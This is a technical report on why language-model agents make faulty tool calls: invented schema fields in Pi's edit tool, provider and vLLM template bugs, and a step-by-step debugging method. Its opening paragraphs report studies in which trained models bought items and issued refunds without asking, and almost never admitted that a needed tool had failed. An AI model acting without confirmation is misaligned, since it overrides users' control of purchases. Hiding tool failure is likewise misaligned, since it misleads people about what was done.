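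Models need training examples of admitting failure to learn to do so when a tool breaks down. Lv and colleagues trained a model to imitate successful transcripts. After 800 steps, it admitted failure in only 0.2% of cases in which a necessary tool had stopped working, down from 12.2% before training. Rewording the tool names and descriptions, which had helped greatly with misleading names, raised the rate only to 2.1%. Adding transcripts that ended in an admission of failure raised it to 99.2%.

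In the study by Kovalenko and Redchych, training on near misses led the model to buy items and issue refunds in the online shop without asking, and its success rate on purchases fell from 32% to 7%. The researchers suspect that practice in choosing between calling a tool and declining weakened the model's habit of asking for confirmation before it acts. They had also tried to make that habit less dependent on particular tools by describing each tool's effects and renaming the office tools in a third of their own examples. This reduced unconfirmed actions only from 24 to 19, compared with seven before any training.

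## Failures reported from deployed systems

Deployed systems have features that most experiments leave out, such as conversations with dozens of earlier tool calls, and harnesses and server software that alter the text sent to and from the model. Developers therefore report faults that no benchmark was designed to detect. However, their reports seldom include a control, and hardly anyone writes up the sessions in which everything worked, so it is hard to tell how common a fault is. If the model is closed, developers also can't check any explanation that involves its training.

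### Invented fields in an edit tool

Ronacher (2026), in *Better Models*, reported in July that two recent Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, sometimes added fields that were not in the schema when they called the edit tool in Pi, a coding agent. Older Claude models did not do this.

The tool replaces exact passages of text. It takes a file path and an array named `edits`, so that one call can make several replacements, and each entry in the array holds an old text and a new text. A failing call looked roughly like this:

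```
{
  "path": "some/file.py",
  "edits": [{
    "oldText": "text to replace",
    "newText": "replacement text",
    "requireUnique": true
  }]
}
```

The model made up the last field. In other calls it added `matchCase`, `in_file`, `notes`, `cost`, or a second, empty pair named `oldText2` and `newText2`. In the invalid calls that Ronacher inspected, the old and new texts were correct to the byte, but Pi rejected the calls and asked the model to try again.

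The fault appeared only in some longer sessions, in which the model had read files, diagnosed a problem and then written an edit of several lines. A fresh request to edit a file never reproduced it, and Ronacher needed another user's transcripts to see it. When he continued that user's session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the history halved the rate. Anthropic's strict mode, which presumably blocks any field the schema does not allow, eliminated the failures in his runs.

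He does not give the number of runs. A small number would be enough for strict mode, because a model that still failed 20% of the time would have only about a 1% chance of completing 20 runs without a failure. The halving is less certain, because it takes roughly 200 runs of each kind to reliably distinguish a 20% failure rate from a 10% one. The rates also come from a single session, so they don't show how often Opus 4.8 fails in Pi generally.

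### Why newer models might do worse

To explain this, Ronacher hypothesises that recent Claude models went through reinforcement learning in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, or something very like it. Claude Code's edit tool has a flat schema, with a file path, an old string, a new string and an optional flag for replacing every occurrence. Ronacher looked through the client's minified code and found that it accepts alternative parameter names, repairs broken character codes and silently drops fields it doesn't recognise. A model that added a stray field in such a harness would still complete the task and receive the reward, so training would do little to discourage the habit.

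He also has a guess about why the names vary so much. In Pi's tool, after closing a string that may be several hundred tokens long, the model has to either end the object or write a comma and continue. If it has learned from Claude Code that an edit can take one more optional field, it may write the comma. It hasn't learned a name for such a field in Pi's schema, so it makes one up each time.

Some of his other observations fit this hypothesis. Opus 4.5 adapted very well to unfamiliar edit tools when it came out, and none of the OpenAI Codex models he tested had the problem. But the hypothesis alone does not explain why fresh prompts worked, and the schema and the session history may also have contributed. In the Pi schema printed in *How to Build a Harness*, the description of the old text ends with "Must be unique in the file." If the schema had this wording when Ronacher ran his tests,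 the model may have taken invented names such as `unique` and `requireUnique` from it. If the session already contained calls with invented fields, the model may have been copying its own mistakes.

A direct test would require training two copies of a model in harnesses that differ only in whether they drop or reject unknown fields. Anthropic could do this. Anyone with an open-weight model and enough computing power could too, but a result from another model would only show that the mechanism is possible. A developer without access to training could replay the failing session with one change at a time.

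| Change to the replayed session | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Replace Pi's tool with a flat one like Claude Code's | The failures should nearly vanish if the model expects that form |
| Add a real optional flag to each edit | The model should use the flag and stop inventing names if it is looking for an optional field |
| Offer an equally nested tool for another job, such as updating long calendar notes | Invented fields here would point to long strings inside nested JSON, not to edit tools |
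| Remove the sentence about uniqueness | Fewer fields like `requireUnique` would mean that some names come from the prompt |
| Delete any earlier failed calls | A lower rate would mean that the model was copying them |

Anthropic does not seem to have replied in public, and nobody seems to have published a controlled reproduction. In the same month, Willison (2026) asked two members of the Claude Code team about their edit tool in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*. Cat Wu said that the team had kept the tool so that Claude Code can show users each change for approval, and that they could probably remove it. She also said that her team works closely with the people who train the models. This is compatible with Ronacher's hypothesis, but she did not say that Anthropic trains the models in Claude Code.

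### Repairing, rejecting or preventing bad calls

Pi originally adopted its nested schema to fix invalid calls. An earlier version of the tool accepted either a single edit or a list of edits, and models kept mixing the two forms, so version 0.63.2 accepted only lists. After Ronacher's report, Pi 0.84.2 added an experimental strict mode for its read, bash, edit and write tools. It also began accepting a single edit object where the schema requires a list.

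According to Ronacher, Anthropic limits the complexity of tool definitions in strict mode and refuses requests that exceed the limit. He presumes that this is why Claude Code doesn't use strict mode.

A harness could instead drop unknown fields, as Claude Code does, but this is only safe for some of them. Dropping `requireUnique` is harmless because Pi's tool requires a unique passage anyway. But dropping `matchCase` when it is set to false would make the tool search differently from what the call specified, and dropping a `newText2` that contains text would lose a whole edit while the model received a success message. Dropping only empty fields and returning an error for the rest would avoid most of these problems.

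Willison (2026) wondered whether harnesses like Pi should carry several edit tools and offer each model the one it handles best. Claude's tool searches for text and replaces it, while OpenAI trains its models to use a patch tool. Anthropic's *text editor tool* already lists one version for Claude 4 models and an earlier one for Claude Sonnet 3.7. A harness that chooses tools this way has to identify the model correctly, which is easy to get wrong. Releasebot's *Earendil Works Release Notes* (2026), a copy of Pi's release notes, describes a fault in which Pi mistook recent Gemini models for older ones if their identifiers had a prefix, and so did not give them strict tools. The fault was fixed on 25 November.

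### Shorter prompts in commercial coding agents

In the interview with Willison, Thariq Shihipar said that the Claude Code team had cut its system prompt by 80% for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Removing examples helped a lot, because the models came up with better approaches than the examples showed. The team also removed many prohibitions, which could confuse a model when they conflicted with a user's later request. Older Claude models still receive the full prompt.

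One of the rewritten instructions had told the model to always verify changes to a user interface. That is good advice for most changes, but not when a user asks for a quick correction to one line of text. Wu's general rule is that an instruction included in every request should be right for every request. "Always call the tool" in a weather prompt would break this rule, because a user might ask where Boston is, which doesn't require a weather lookup.

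Willison quotes similar advice from OpenAI for GPT-5.6. In a sample of OpenAI's internal tests on coding agents, leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10% to 15% and reduced total tokens by 41% to 66%. Neither company has published the prompts it compared or separated the effect of examples from that of length. Still, the advice about examples agrees with what Hasan and colleagues found for tool descriptions.

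### The same model from different providers

An open-weight model can fail for a developer on one server and work for another developer elsewhere. Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, has published a test for this. As EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* explains, the test sends Moonshot's own set of conversations and tools to a provider and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's official service. It measures whether the provider's calls fit their schemas and whether the model calls tools on the same requests. For the second measure it uses the F1 score,

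$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the share of the provider's calls that match a call by the official service, and $R$ is the share of the official service's calls that the provider also made.

The first three rows below come from vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer's account of running Kimi K2 on the vLLM server software. The rest come from Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* and a test on 15 November 2025.

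| Model and service | Calls | Calls that fit the schema |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2, Moonshot | 1,286 | 1,286 |
| Kimi K2, vLLM before repairs | 248 | 218 |
| Kimi K2, vLLM after repairs | 1,325 | 1,007 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot | 1,958 | 1,958 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot Turbo | 1,984 | 1,984 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, Fireworks | 1,703 | 1,703 |

Every call made through Fireworks, a hosting company, matched its schema, but the model made 13% fewer calls there than on Moonshot's service, a difference that schema accuracy alone would not show. Some of the difference may be harmless, because at the test's temperature of 1.0 the model can call a tool on one run and not on another, given the same request.

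Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports widespread differences between the company's own service and those of other providers. Users had reported odd benchmark scores, and the company traced many of them to the wrong sampling settings. Its service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 in thinking mode and checks that the harness sends the model's earlier reasoning back correctly. Moonshot has an interest in these comparisons because it sells access to the official service, but it has published most of the tests, which anyone can repeat.

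### Three faults between Kimi K2 and vLLM

An engineer who ran Kimi K2 on vLLM 0.11.0 got 218 valid tool calls from a test in which the official service produced almost 1,300. Nearly all the other replies ended normally as plain text, so a developer looking only at error messages would have seen very few of the failures.

Most of the loss occurred because the prompt lacked the opening of the assistant's turn. Kimi's template has a setting that adds this opening, but vLLM did not pass the setting on. For security, vLLM passes only settings that the template function names explicitly, and Kimi's function accepted this one through a catch-all parameter. The prompt therefore ended after the user's message, and the model continued the text without starting a reply.

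Another fault affected conversations that already contained tool calls. When a message contained a call but no text, vLLM turned the empty text into a list with one empty item, and Kimi's template printed that list into the prompt.

```
END OF THE PROMPT, BEFORE THE FIX
... END-OF-TURN

END OF THE PROMPT, AFTER THE FIX
... END-OF-TURN ASSISTANT-TURN assistant START-OF-TEXT

AN EARLIER TOOL CALL, BEFORE THE FIX
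ASSISTANT-TURN assistant START-OF-TEXT
[{'type': 'text', 'text': ''}] START-OF-CALLS ...

AN EARLIER TOOL CALL, AFTER THE FIX
ASSISTANT-TURN assistant START-OF-TEXT START-OF-CALLS ...
```

Moonshot fixed both faults in the files it distributes with the model. It declared the setting explicitly and made the template handle lists as well as plain text.

The last fault was in vLLM's parser. Kimi gives each call an identifier such as `functions.search:2`, and the parser took the function's name from the part after the dot. Sometimes the model wrote only `search:2`, and because there was no dot, the parser raised an error and discarded an otherwise correct call. Moonshot's engineers explained that the model can pick up such identifiers from the conversation, for example when another system wrote the earlier calls. Their own service renames all earlier identifiers before the model reads them.

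Pi had a related problem when users switched models mid-session. According to Pi's *Changelog*, it used to pass the old model's reasoning to the new one as plain text. The new model treated this text as part of its own replies and, as in the previous case, took the history as an example of how to write, so it could start writing its reasoning into the visible answer.

After the repairs, Kimi K2 on vLLM made about as many calls as it did on the official service, with an F1 score of 83.6%, but 24% of its calls still failed validation. Some were for tools missing from the current request, such as an image generator from earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which uses constrained decoding to allow only the tools in the request. The official score of 100% therefore reflects both the model and the Enforcer, so a provider without the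 Enforcer could score lower even if it ran the model perfectly.

### Telling a model's fault from a template's or a parser's

The engineer's method suggests starting with the checks closest to the output, which take little effort, and checking the model last.

1. Read the raw output before the parser handles it. If it contains a correct call, the parser is at fault. If it breaks off in the middle of a call, the model ran out of tokens. Pi used to treat cut-off replies of this kind from Google's models as normal tool use.
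2. If the output has no correct call, read the exact prompt. It should open the assistant's turn, contain every field of every schema (the early K2-Horizon software left some out) and show earlier calls in the model's own format. For subtle faults, compare the token numbers too, because two different tokens can look the same as text.
3. Fill in the model's template outside the server and send the finished string to the server's plain completion endpoint. If the failures stop, as most of Kimi's did, the server is applying the template wrongly. If they continue, compare the string with an example from the model's maker, since the template may itself be wrong.
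4. Send the same requests to the maker's own service with the same sampling settings. If they succeed there, look for differences in how the two services run the model, including safeguards like the Enforcer.
5. Replay the failing turn with a shorter history. Remove the earlier reasoning, then any failed calls, and finally everything except the last request.
6. If the call still fails, the cause is probably the model or its fit with the schema. Try a flatter schema, a different description or another model, and turn on strict mode last, because it can hide the fault without revealing the cause.

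With a closed model, a developer cannot carry out the second and third steps or see the completely raw output, and can only change the history, the schema and the settings. Each step also needs enough runs to reveal an intermittent fault. A fault that occurs in 20% of runs has about a one-in-three chance of not appearing in five runs, so five runs without an error do not show that a fix worked.
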